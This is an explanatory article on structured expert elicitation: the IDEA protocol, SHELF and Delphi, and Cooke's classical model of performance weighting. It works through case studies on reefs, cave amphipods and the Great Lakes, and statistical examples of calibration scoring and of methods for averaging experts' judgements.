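One repeatable method is the IDEA protocol, named after its steps: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts look into a set of questions and answer them privately, see one another's answers, discuss the differences, and answer privately again. The organisers then average the second answers. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The protocol began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later tested all the steps together in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, depending mainly on how clear the questions already are, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks.

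### Writing questions with a checkable answer

Suppose the manager of the seabed fishery asks ten experts, "Is the habitat declining?" Some may think of the area it covers and others of the number of species in it, and they may also have different periods in mind, such as the past year or the next twenty years. Their answers will differ even if they agree about the seabed.

A better question would be "What percentage of the seabed inside the fishery's boundary will living sponges cover in the camera survey of March 2028?" This specifies the quantity, place, date, unit and method, so somebody could later look up the answer. Being this specific is useful even if the survey never takes place, because the organisers have to decide what they mean by decline before anyone estimates it.

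To estimate probabilities, the guide recommends asking about frequencies, which people misread less often. The manager could ask, "Out of 100 habitats like this one, in how many would sponge cover fall by more than a fifth within five years?" At least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, should review the draft questions. A panel that meets in person can answer about 15 to 20 questions in a day before it tires.

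### Choosing the experts

Organisers often look for experts with the best reputations. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether such people give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants briefly described their careers, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do, from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field.

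The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was high even in workshops where most people had heard each other speak for only about a minute. But the ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. The correlation between how highly a person was rated and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. A negative correlation means more highly rated people made smaller errors.

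Reputation may still carry a little information. Each workshop had at most 25 people, so only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant, and after discussion the correlation was negative in five of the six workshops. All the participants were professionals chosen for relevant training or experience, so the result does not show that a random member of the public would do as well.

Each group's average was about as accurate as its best-regarded member or more accurate, except in one workshop, where that member did slightly better. This comparison favours the groups, because Burgman and colleagues used the group's average after discussion but the individual's answers before it. Some of the groups' advantage may therefore come from the discussion rather than averaging.

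In their guide, Hemming and colleagues advise choosing experts mainly by whether they can understand the questions. They also advise looking for differences in age, gender, culture, education and specialism, as a rough way of finding people who think differently. People with the same training may make the same mistakes, and averaging cannot cancel a mistake that everyone makes. They suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people because some will drop out, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

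### The four-step question

For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in a fixed order. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, give a wording that amounts to this:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

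The words "realistically" and "plausible" are meant to discourage uselessly wide ranges. Experts usually have to give a confidence between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would mean they thought the truth was more likely to be outside their range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable. The organisers therefore rescale every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best estimate, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, then:

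new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 10 and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 6 and 18. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 4 to 5.3 and the upper from 8 to 10.7, so the new range is 4.7 to 20.7. If rescaling produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of starfish, they cut the range off at the lowest or highest possible value.

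This rule is simple but only approximate. If the expert's belief followed a bell curve with a longer upper side, the 80% range would be about 3.9 to 22.2. Stretching a range in proportion therefore tends to make it too narrow, and shrinking one from 95% to 80% tends to leave it too wide. According to the guide, the approximation is acceptable because the rescaled ranges mainly help experts compare answers, and more elaborate methods made little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Experts see their rescaled ranges and can change them in the second round. Without that round, the rescaled figures need more careful use.

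The four-step question asks experts for a confidence level, even though it is changed later, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when someone else sets the level. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared this question with a three-point version, in which the organisers set the confidence level. The experts estimated disease rates or numbers of marine invertebrates. Over three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues describe as much less overconfidence than earlier studies had found. The four-step version did better than the three-point version, with a standardised effect of 0.61, usually considered moderate. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost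 nothing to very large.

There is less support for asking for the range before the best estimate. This order is meant to stop experts from staying too close to their best estimate, and to bring more evidence to mind by having them think about extremes first. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this in three online experiments with 550 members of the public, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. The order made a significant difference to accuracy in only one of nine comparisons, and it did not affect calibration. Mandel and colleagues conclude that scepticism is warranted. All nine comparisons favoured giving the range first, though, and average errors were about 1.5 to 2 percentage points smaller, on errors of about 20 points. Asking for the range first takes no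 extra work, so organisers may as well do it, but the benefit is likely to be small.

When the quantity is a probability, the protocol drops the fourth question because few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. The expert gives only a lowest, highest and best probability.

### Showing the answers and discussing them

After the first round, the organisers correct obvious mistakes, such as a lowest value entered in the box for the highest, and check with the expert when unsure. They send everyone a graph of each expert's best estimate and range, labelled by code name, with the group's average and any comments. A facilitator asks the experts with the highest and lowest answers to explain them, and asks the others what could make the true value that high or low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and find misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

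The guide illustrates the benefit with a question about crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. One group estimated the number of starfish that observers would see per survey tow on a particular reef. All but one of the experts gave a best estimate of 0.5 or less, but one very high answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The observers later recorded 0.14 per tow.

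Practitioners disagree about when to give experts background data. Hemming and colleagues would hold the data back until the discussion, so that the first estimates come from each expert's own reasoning and sources. *A Vulnerability Assessment of Fish and Invertebrates to Climate Change*, which covered species off the north-eastern United States, instead used species profiles, which took about three to six hours each to prepare, so that all the experts started from the same information.

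Holding data back helps keep the experts' first answers independent. If ten experts start from the same graph, they may all extend its trend, and all be wrong if conditions change. But some questions are hard to answer without data. An expert judging how a cave animal will respond to the farms and roads above its cave needs to know what is there. In such a case, the organisers can supply facts about the site at the start and hold back earlier estimates of the answer.

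Finally, the organisers average the second-round lowest values, best estimates and highest values separately. They usually weight the experts equally, but can instead weight them based on their answers to seed questions. They leave out anyone who withdrew after the first round, and publish the individual answers beside the averages so that readers can see how much the experts differed.

### Delphi and the Sheffield method

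IDEA modifies the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts answer a survey privately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. *Regional inequalities and substitutability of health resources in the Czech Republic* recommends Delphi for deciding how much weight to give different health resources, and describes the method's aim as consensus. IDEA keeps the private answers and the feedback but adds a facilitated discussion, usually stops after two rounds, and leaves any remaining disagreement in the result.

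Delphi does not require experts to meet, so it is cheap, can be run by email, and makes it hard for a senior person to dominate. Its weakness is that it aims for consensus. If the answers move closer together over four rounds, readers cannot tell from the final figures whether the experts learned from one another or those with unusual views got tired of defending them.

The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, also starts with experts' private answers but ends with one probability distribution for the whole group. Fitzgerald, Smith and colleagues (2021) used it in *Using expert knowledge to support Endangered Species Act decision-making for data-deficient species* to assess three species of cave amphipod, small crustaceans that live in groundwater in Virginia and West Virginia. One of the species was known from only three specimens. The US government had to decide whether to protect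 the three species, and the law did not allow it to decline because there were too few data.

Seven experts met by video for eight hours in total. For each site, each expert privately gave the lowest and highest plausible values for the probability that the population would survive four generations, or about 10 to 20 years. They then gave a median and two quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely ranges. After discussing their reasons, they had to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after listening to them. Software fitted a smooth curve to the agreed values.

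The imaginary observer lets experts settle on a group answer without giving up their own opinions. A forceful person can still dominate the discussion, so Fitzgerald and colleagues added a step in which each expert first wrote down the observer's view privately. SHELF also needs everyone present at the same time. When one expert lost connection, the group had to produce its curve for that site without that person's estimates.

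The main advantage of SHELF is the curve, which a model can use directly. IDEA's four questions do not define a curve, because they don't specify whether the best estimate is an average, a median or the most likely value, or how likely values outside the range are. An analyst who needs a curve has to make those assumptions and should tell the experts about them. SHELF suits a few important quantities and a small panel that can meet, while IDEA suits a longer list of questions and experts in different countries. Organisers can also combine methods. *Health and welfare of rabbits farmed in different production systems*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, used a Sheffield workshop and a quicker survey for how common welfare problems were and how long they lasted.

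Fitzgerald and colleagues call their results accurate, meaning that the curves represent what the experts believed. This is a weaker claim than saying the beliefs were right, which nobody could check because they concerned a population's survival over the next 10 to 20 years.

### Numbers and verbal grades

Grades such as "good" and "poor" are quick to choose, and some experts dislike giving numbers for things they know only roughly. But a grade doesn't show how uncertain the expert is, and two experts can choose the same grade for different reasons.

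The amphipod assessment reports both the curves and the grades derived from them, so it shows what information a grade can lose. Fitzgerald and colleagues turned each curve into a level of confidence that the population would survive, based on how much of the curve was above a survival probability of 0.5. Confidence was "high" if more than 90% of the curve was above 0.5, "medium" for 70% to 90%, "low" for 50% to 70%, and "very low" for less than 50%.

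| Site | Median probability of survival | 90% credible interval | Share of curve above 0.5 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonner Mountain Cave | 0.72 | 0.44–0.90 | 91% | high |
| Cassell-Windy Cave | 0.73 | 0.37–0.96 | 85% | medium |
| Silers Cave | 0.48 | 0.19–0.77 | 47% | very low |

Cassell-Windy has a slightly higher median than Bonner Mountain but a lower grade, because the experts were less certain about it. A manager who saw only the grades might think Cassell-Windy's population was in more danger, but the better response might be to survey the cave. At Silers Cave, "very low" confidence might suggest that the population is almost sure to disappear, although the experts gave it close to an even chance of surviving.

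It is better to ask experts for numbers and convert them to grades afterwards, because a grade cannot be converted back to the expert's original number. A grade of "medium", for example, could mean 0.6 or 0.8. The grades are still useful as a summary because readers can look up the numbers and the rule used to convert them.

### The Great Barrier Reef experiment

Hemming and colleagues could compare their participants' reef forecasts with later measurements, which is rarely possible in expert elicitation. They asked 14 questions, half about living things, such as starfish density and the catch of coral trout, and half about physical conditions, such as river discharge and air temperature.

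In February 2016 the organisers emailed 305 people, of whom 101 agreed to take part and 76 completed the first round. The organisers then randomly divided these 76 into eight groups of nine or ten. Participants had two weeks for their first estimates and ten days for discussion by email, and 58 of them stayed for the second round. The exercise took five weeks. Measurements later provided answers to 13 of the 14 questions. The other, about stranded turtles, had no usable answer because the methods for collecting and reporting data changed during the study.

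The organisers could not have picked the best forecasters from their CVs. Participants gave their years of experience and rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10 in each of five subjects, but neither was a useful guide to their accuracy in that subject. Affiliation, age and previous work as an adviser on the reef made no clear difference either. For coral reefs and starfish, though, accuracy was judged on a single question, which is a noisy measure of skill, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

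To compare accuracy across questions with different units, Hemming and colleagues rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. They then calculated the error as

error = |log₁₀((truth + 1) / (estimate + 1))|

and averaged it over the questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is normally about 0.3. In the first round, the median individual scored 0.042 and the median group 0.032. When the truth is near the bottom of the scale, these scores correspond to missing it by about 10% and 8% of the range of answers.

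Groups were also more consistent than individuals, so using a group reduced the risk of a very bad result. However, averaging did not correct overconfidence. In the first round, the 80% intervals of both the median individual and the median group contained the truth only 69% of the time.

In the second round, the median group's error fell to 0.027, and its 80% intervals contained the truth for ten of the 13 questions (77%), only one more than the nine (69%) in the first round. The intervals were about as wide as before, so the groups had not improved their calibration by widening them. Four groups gained one correct interval, one group lost one, and three did not change.

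Participants seldom changed their answers. Those who stayed typically revised three best estimates and seven ranges. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, and typically two-thirds of a person's changes were in the right direction. Only 52% of the changes in the groups' averages were in the right direction, little better than chance. The groups could still become more accurate overall because some corrections were large. For example, one participant who had confused starfish density with the percentage of coral cover changed their density estimate from 60 to 0.6.

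Larger groups brought no further benefit. By the second round, the eight groups had shrunk to five to nine people. Combining all 58 participants gave an error of 0.029, about the same as an average group, and the combined intervals contained the true value 69% of the time in both rounds. Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 12 people, because about a quarter of their participants withdrew. Keeping the first-round answers of people who withdrew made the final results slightly worse.

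The experiment had no control group that answered twice without seeing or discussing other people's answers, so the second-round gains may have come from the discussion or just from a second look at the questions. News also reached the participants during the discussion period, when reports of coral bleaching became widespread and estimates for the bleaching question typically rose. The evidence that groups beat the typical individual is stronger, because groups did so in the first round, before any discussion or feedback.

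### How an elicitation goes wrong

Ambiguous wording usually shows in the graph of first-round answers. The estimates may form two clusters, or one expert may give a narrow range far from everyone else's. The agencies that collect the reef data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but the answers to two questions, on bleaching and on days with warm water, were still widely scattered because the experts interpreted them differently. The organisers clarified both questions before the second round. Ambiguity is harder to find when all the experts misread a question in the same way, because their answers are then close together. Asking a few of them to restate the question in their own words can reveal the problem.

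The effect of a leading title is also hard to detect in the answers. If the fishery manager titles the form "Survey on the collapse of our seabed", the title may push every estimate in the same direction without making the estimates more scattered. The organisers could send the form with a neutral title to a random half of the experts and compare the two sets of answers, but with ten experts only a large effect would stand out. A simpler check is to show the title and covering email to someone outside the project and ask which answer the organisers seem to want. If the person can tell, the organisers should rewrite the title and email.

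If the answer options are too coarse, most experts will pick the same one even when they disagree. Closing the fishery was the better choice when the probability of decline was above 0.4. Suppose the form offers "unlikely (10% to 50%)" as an option. An expert who believes the probability is 0.3 and one who believes it is 0.45 will both tick it, although their estimates support opposite decisions. The organisers may then report agreement on the point that matters most. They should ask for a number, or at least set the options so that the decision threshold falls between two of them.

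Pressure towards consensus shows when second-round answers move towards the average, or towards a senior person's answer, without new evidence. The ranges may also narrow, which makes the group look better informed than it is. Hemming and colleagues found little sign of this in their reef study, where people mostly kept to their first answers. They criticise the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the Red List of threatened species, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for policies that call for consensus in group judgements with little or no advice on how to reach it. Keeping the first-round answers lets a reviewer see who changed their answers, and the record of the discussion should show why.

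Organisers can sometimes see from the list of names, before anyone answers a question, that they have recruited by reputation, for example if most of the experts trained together or recommended one another. When the reef participants nominated experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. Yet the 80% intervals of the women who took part contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men. The women's intervals were somewhat wider, and because Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics, one such difference could have arisen by chance. But peers had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants, so a panel built only from recommendations would have missed them. It is reasonable to start a list with recommendations if the organisers also advertise openly and approach people whom nobody has named.

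## Scoring and combining the experts

Reputation and experience are poor guides to which experts will be accurate, so some organisers test the experts. According to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the best-known method for doing this is Roger Cooke's classical model. The organisers ask the experts seed questions as well as target questions, which are the ones they need answered. They score the seed answers for calibration and informativeness, then use the scores to weight each expert's target answers.

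### From answers to a calibration score

For every question, each expert gives the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The organisers count how many of the true values for the seed questions fall in each of the four ranges, or bins. Call the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) p and the shares the expert actually obtained s. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

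where an empty bin adds nothing. I is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The organisers multiply it by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, because the same gap is stronger evidence over 100 questions than over ten.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some gap by chance. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. This distribution has three degrees of freedom because three of the four shares determine the last one. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the expert's.

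Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For expert A, I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. For expert B, I = 0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6 = 1.057, and multiplying by 20 gives 21.1.

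A's score of 0.83 means that, by the chi-squared approximation, a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as A or worse about 83% of the time, so A's answers give no reason to doubt A's probabilities. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B or worse only about once in 10,000. Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only one should have. Neither score is the share of questions the expert got right or the probability that the expert is well calibrated.

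The approximation is rough with so few questions. Each bin must hold a whole number of true values, so the best fit with ten questions is 1, 4, 4, 1, which gives the highest possible score of 0.83.

### Information and weights

To score informativeness, the organisers take the smallest range that covers the true value and every expert's percentiles for a question, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then measure how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than a flat distribution over that range. If r is the share of the range that each bin covers, the information score for the question is

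p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions. Suppose the range for one question runs from 0 to 100. If expert A's percentiles are 20, 40 and 70, A scores 0.39. If B's are 45, 50 and 55, B scores 1.76.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If these were A's and B's average information scores, their products would be about 0.32 and 0.00017, and A would get 99.95% of the weight. B is more than four times as informative, but A's calibration score is over 8,000 times as high. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Experts therefore cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

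The organisers also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below it. To choose the cut-off, they try different values, score each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The cut-off also encourages honesty, because with it experts can expect to score highest over many questions by stating what they really believe.

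The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. If two experts have weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 that a value is below 10, the combined probability is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.34. In a common variant, each expert's weight varies by question, so an expert who is usually informative but gives a very wide range on one question gets less weight on that question.

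### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues on invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. The researchers wanted to know what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would have been worth if the St Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean-going ships in, had never opened. Nobody can measure that, but official reports would soon give the actual figures for 2006, such as the weight of the commercial catch. The researchers used 13 of these figures for seed questions, which they asked alongside 41 target questions.

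The nine experts' calibration scores ranged from less than two in a billion to 0.45, and the expert with the lowest score gave the most informative answers. Seven experts received no weight. The other two, with calibration scores of 0.45 and 0.10, received weights of 0.65 and 0.35. The second expert's weight was higher than calibration alone would give because that expert's answers were more informative. The weighted pair had a combined calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for all nine experts weighted equally. This comparison favours the weighted pair because the researchers used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to judge the result.

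Equal weighting and performance weighting gave similar medians for the target questions, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider under equal weighting. Much uncertainty remained even with performance weighting. The median estimate of the loss to sport fishing was $106 million a year, with a 5% chance that the loss exceeded $800 million.

### Does weighting help on new questions?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies done since 2006, with 516 experts. At the usual 5% level, the calibration test did not reject 133 of the experts, about a quarter. If all the experts had been well calibrated, about 95% should have passed. Most panels had at least one expert who passed and could be given more weight. But in the 33 earliest of these studies, according to Colson and Cooke, about a fifth of the panels had no such expert,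 and weighting cannot make up for that.

Cooke and colleagues tested the weights on seed questions they had not used to set them. They calculated the weights from about 80% of the seed questions and scored the combination on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they did this 45 times and averaged the results. Performance weighting had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the studies were independent and each method were equally likely to score higher, performance weighting would score higher in at least 42 of them about once in 5.5 million times.

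Performance weighting had a slightly lower average calibration score than equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54), but its answers were informative enough to give it a higher combined score, which is calibration multiplied by informativeness. A manager who mainly wants the true value to fall within the stated range could reasonably prefer equal weighting. The combined score under performance weighting was typically 2.1 times that under equal weighting when the best expert in the panel had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 times in other panels.

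*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to Cooke's earlier comparisons. The first is that the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. The second is that success was judged by the same formula used to set the weights, the product of calibration and information. Using some questions to set the weights and the rest to test them answers only the first objection.

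Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the medians were to the true values, which neither score directly rewards. The typical error of a simple average of the experts' medians was 1.57 times that of the performance-weighted combination. The performance-weighted error was therefore about 36% smaller, although they describe the combination as "58% closer to the truth". It was only about 18% smaller than the error of an equal weighting of whole distributions, so part of the 36% comes from averaging medians instead of distributions. They don't describe holding back any seed questions for this comparison, so it probably favours performance weighting.

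A simulation provides a cleaner test, though not of real experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, and scored their combined judgements on new questions using a standard measure of error for percentiles. Without a cut-off, performance weighting had errors 16% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the optimised cut-off, which left nearly all the weight on one or two experts, errors ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher. It may therefore be better to give more weight to the better experts without excluding nearly everyone else.

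### Few seeds and unstable weights

Critics object that most studies use too few seed questions to distinguish the experts. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) used data from 49 studies with 7 to 21 seed questions each, and 21 of the studies had exactly 10.

Ten questions are enough to show that expert B is poorly calibrated, but they can't show that expert A is well calibrated. A's counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 give the best possible score on ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 2.6% chance of getting these counts, while an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, missing equally often on each side, has a 3.2% chance. Adding questions helps slowly. In Calleo's simulations, even 30 independent questions identified only 65% of experts whose 90% ranges were about two-thirds of the correct width.

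With so few seed questions, changing a few of the questions can change the experts' weights a great deal. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Across the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

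In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the usual form of weighting took the final answer from a single expert. This brings back some of the difficulty of choosing one adviser, although the expert has at least passed a test.

Related seed questions also cause a problem. Suppose all ten ask about water temperature at different sites in the same summer, and there is an unexpected heatwave. Every true value may fall in an expert's top bin, even if the expert is well calibrated over many summers. The formula counts this one surprise as ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, ten moderately or strongly related questions led the test to reject 10% to 14% of well-calibrated experts instead of 5%. Adding more questions of the same kind makes this worse, because the apparent evidence grows faster than the real evidence. With 100 strongly related questions, the test rejected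 68% of well-calibrated experts.

When seed questions are related, Calleo proposes scoring experts as if there were fewer questions. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. Calleo's main estimate is that the 21 questions held about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had originally scored below 0.001, and after the correction only one came close to 0.05. Treating the questions as independent had exaggerated the evidence against the panel, but the panel was still poorly calibrated. The size of the correction depends on the analyst's assumptions, because a single set of true values cannot fully separate the effect of an unusual year from a bias that all the experts share.

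Experts who answer many independent seed questions well may still answer the target questions badly. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge seed questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and scores on them don't predict experts' performance in their own field. Questions closely related to the targets are harder to find. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) ask whether analysts who cannot find them should use less relevant questions or weight all experts equally.

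Researchers can seldom check how well experts' skill on seed questions carries over to the target questions. Of the 45 studies in Cooke's database up to 2006, only two later obtained true values for target questions, and none of the 33 studies after 2006 had done so when Colson and Cooke reviewed them. The evidence for performance weighting therefore comes almost entirely from tests that weight experts using some seed questions and score the combined judgements on others.

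### The reply from scrambled panels

Weighting experts by their scores would be pointless if the scores differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested for this by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They scrambled each study's panel 1,000 times and compared the real panel with the scrambled ones.

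If no expert were consistently better than the others, the real panel's average calibration score should be above 95% of the scrambled averages in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. The real average was above the scrambled median in 42 studies, when chance alone would put it there in about half. Scrambling lowers the average because it spreads the poor answers around and leaves fewer people with consistently good ones.

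This is strong evidence that experts differ. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also disproves equal weighting, which they say assumes there are no lasting differences. But equal weighting can still be sensible when the organisers cannot measure the differences well, just as a basketball coach may know that some players shoot better than others and still be unable to pick the best from ten shots each. The scrambled panels also contain only seed questions, so they cannot show that the best experts on the seeds are the best on the targets.

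Organisers don't always have to settle the dispute over weighting. They can calculate the answer with both kinds of weighting, then leave out each seed question in turn and recalculate. If every version puts the probability of harm on the same side of the decision threshold, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, organisers should report the different answers and how many experts each one relies on.

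Small differences between weightings matter more when a decision is close. In the Great Lakes study, both weightings gave similar medians, which is reassuring about the general size of the losses. But Rothlisberger and colleagues compared $1.45 billion in future losses from invasive species over 50 years with $1.41 billion in transport savings. A fall of only 3% in the estimated losses would reverse that comparison, so similar medians are not enough to support it.

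### Averaging percentiles or distributions

Organisers who weight all experts equally still have to decide what to average. The simplest method is to average the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. The classical model instead averages the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. The two methods can give very different answers when experts disagree.

Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions puts about half the probability near each expert's range and at most 5% between 1 and 10. The combined 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11.

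The choice of averaging method could change a decision. Suppose the numbers are percentage points of sponge cover that the fishery's seabed will lose, and a loss of more than 8 counts as decline. Averaging the distributions puts the chance of decline at about 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4, so the manager should close the fishery. Averaging the percentiles makes decline look very unlikely, even though one of the two experts is almost certain of a serious loss, so the manager would leave the fishery open.

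Colson and Cooke compared averaging experts' percentiles with averaging their distributions in 33 studies, weighting the experts equally in both methods. Averaging percentiles gave more informative answers in all but one study, but its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.0001 in four. The lowest calibration score from averaging distributions was 0.04. Averaging distributions had the higher product of calibration and information scores in 23 of the 33 studies.

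The case for the simpler method is that averaging distributions can make the combined range too wide, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued in 2013. This happens when the experts are individually well calibrated. But most of the experts in these studies were overconfident, so the extra width usually helped. When the experts' ranges are similar, the two methods give similar answers.

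The IDEA protocol averages the lowest values, best estimates and highest values separately, so its combined ranges have the same weakness. This may be one reason averaging did not correct overconfidence in the Great Barrier Reef experiment. Organisers can keep the simple averages for the discussion, but for the final result they can fit a distribution to each expert's answers and average the distributions.

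### Checking ratings without seed questions

For a harm that has never happened, organisers may not find a seed question that resembles the target. They can still check for signs that the ratings are unreliable, but these checks cannot measure calibration.

Organisers can check an expert's consistency by asking the same question again some weeks later, among other questions and without showing the first answer. If the expert gives a probability of 0.2 the first time and 0.6 the second, with no new evidence in between, a decision with a threshold of 0.4 would depend on which day the organisers asked. They can also compare how much each expert's answers change with how much answers vary between experts. If the two are about equal, the apparent disagreement in the panel may be mostly noise, and there is little point in ranking the experts as optimists and pessimists. An expert who gives the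 same answer twice can still be wrong, and may only be remembering the first answer.

Organisers can also check whether an expert's related answers are consistent. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that someone will attempt a certain kind of attack with an AI model's help next year, and a 20% chance that at least one attempt succeeds if any are made. Together these imply a 2% chance of a successful attack. If the expert puts that chance at 5% when asked directly, at least one of the three answers must be wrong.

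Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers for different periods are consistent, although consistent answers can still all be far too low. A steady 5% chance each year means a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five years. An expert who says 5% for one year and 6% for five must expect the danger almost to disappear after the first year. There might be a good reason for that, so the organisers should ask before correcting anything. They should also place the related questions some distance apart, because experts who see them together can make the numbers fit without thinking harder about the harm.

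When experts write down their reasons, other people can check parts of a rating. An expert who thinks an attack is unlikely might explain that a necessary material is hard to buy, that few people have the skill to use it, and that the authorities would notice. Someone can investigate each claim now, even though nobody can observe the rate of attacks. Some claims may also provide seed questions, such as how many of ten test orders suppliers will refuse. A good score on that question would support the expert's view of suppliers, but not the view that few people have the skill to use the material.

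Outside reviewers can find a missing route to harm, a misread study or a question that favours one answer. They are more useful if they see the evidence and make their own estimates before they see the panel's, because the panel's numbers would be hard to ignore. A separately recruited second panel can do the same more thoroughly. If its ratings are very different, the first panel probably understated its uncertainty. If they are similar, the organisers still need to check whether both panels relied on the same evidence.

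*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's judgements on questions that nobody can yet score against outcomes. This gives them a reason to consider how other well-informed forecasters would see the evidence. It can measure how well they understand one another's thinking, but a forecaster can score well by predicting a mistake that all the others make.

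### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

Close agreement in a panel may mean that the experts are right, or that they are wrong in the same way. The organisers can't tell how far the answers are from the truth by looking at how much they differ from one another.

Suppose ten experts estimate a percentage, and each has a typical error of 10 points. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and approaches 1 if they all make the same mistake. The typical spread of their answers is 10 × √(1 − ρ), and the typical error of their average is 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10).

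| Correlation between errors | Typical spread of the answers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

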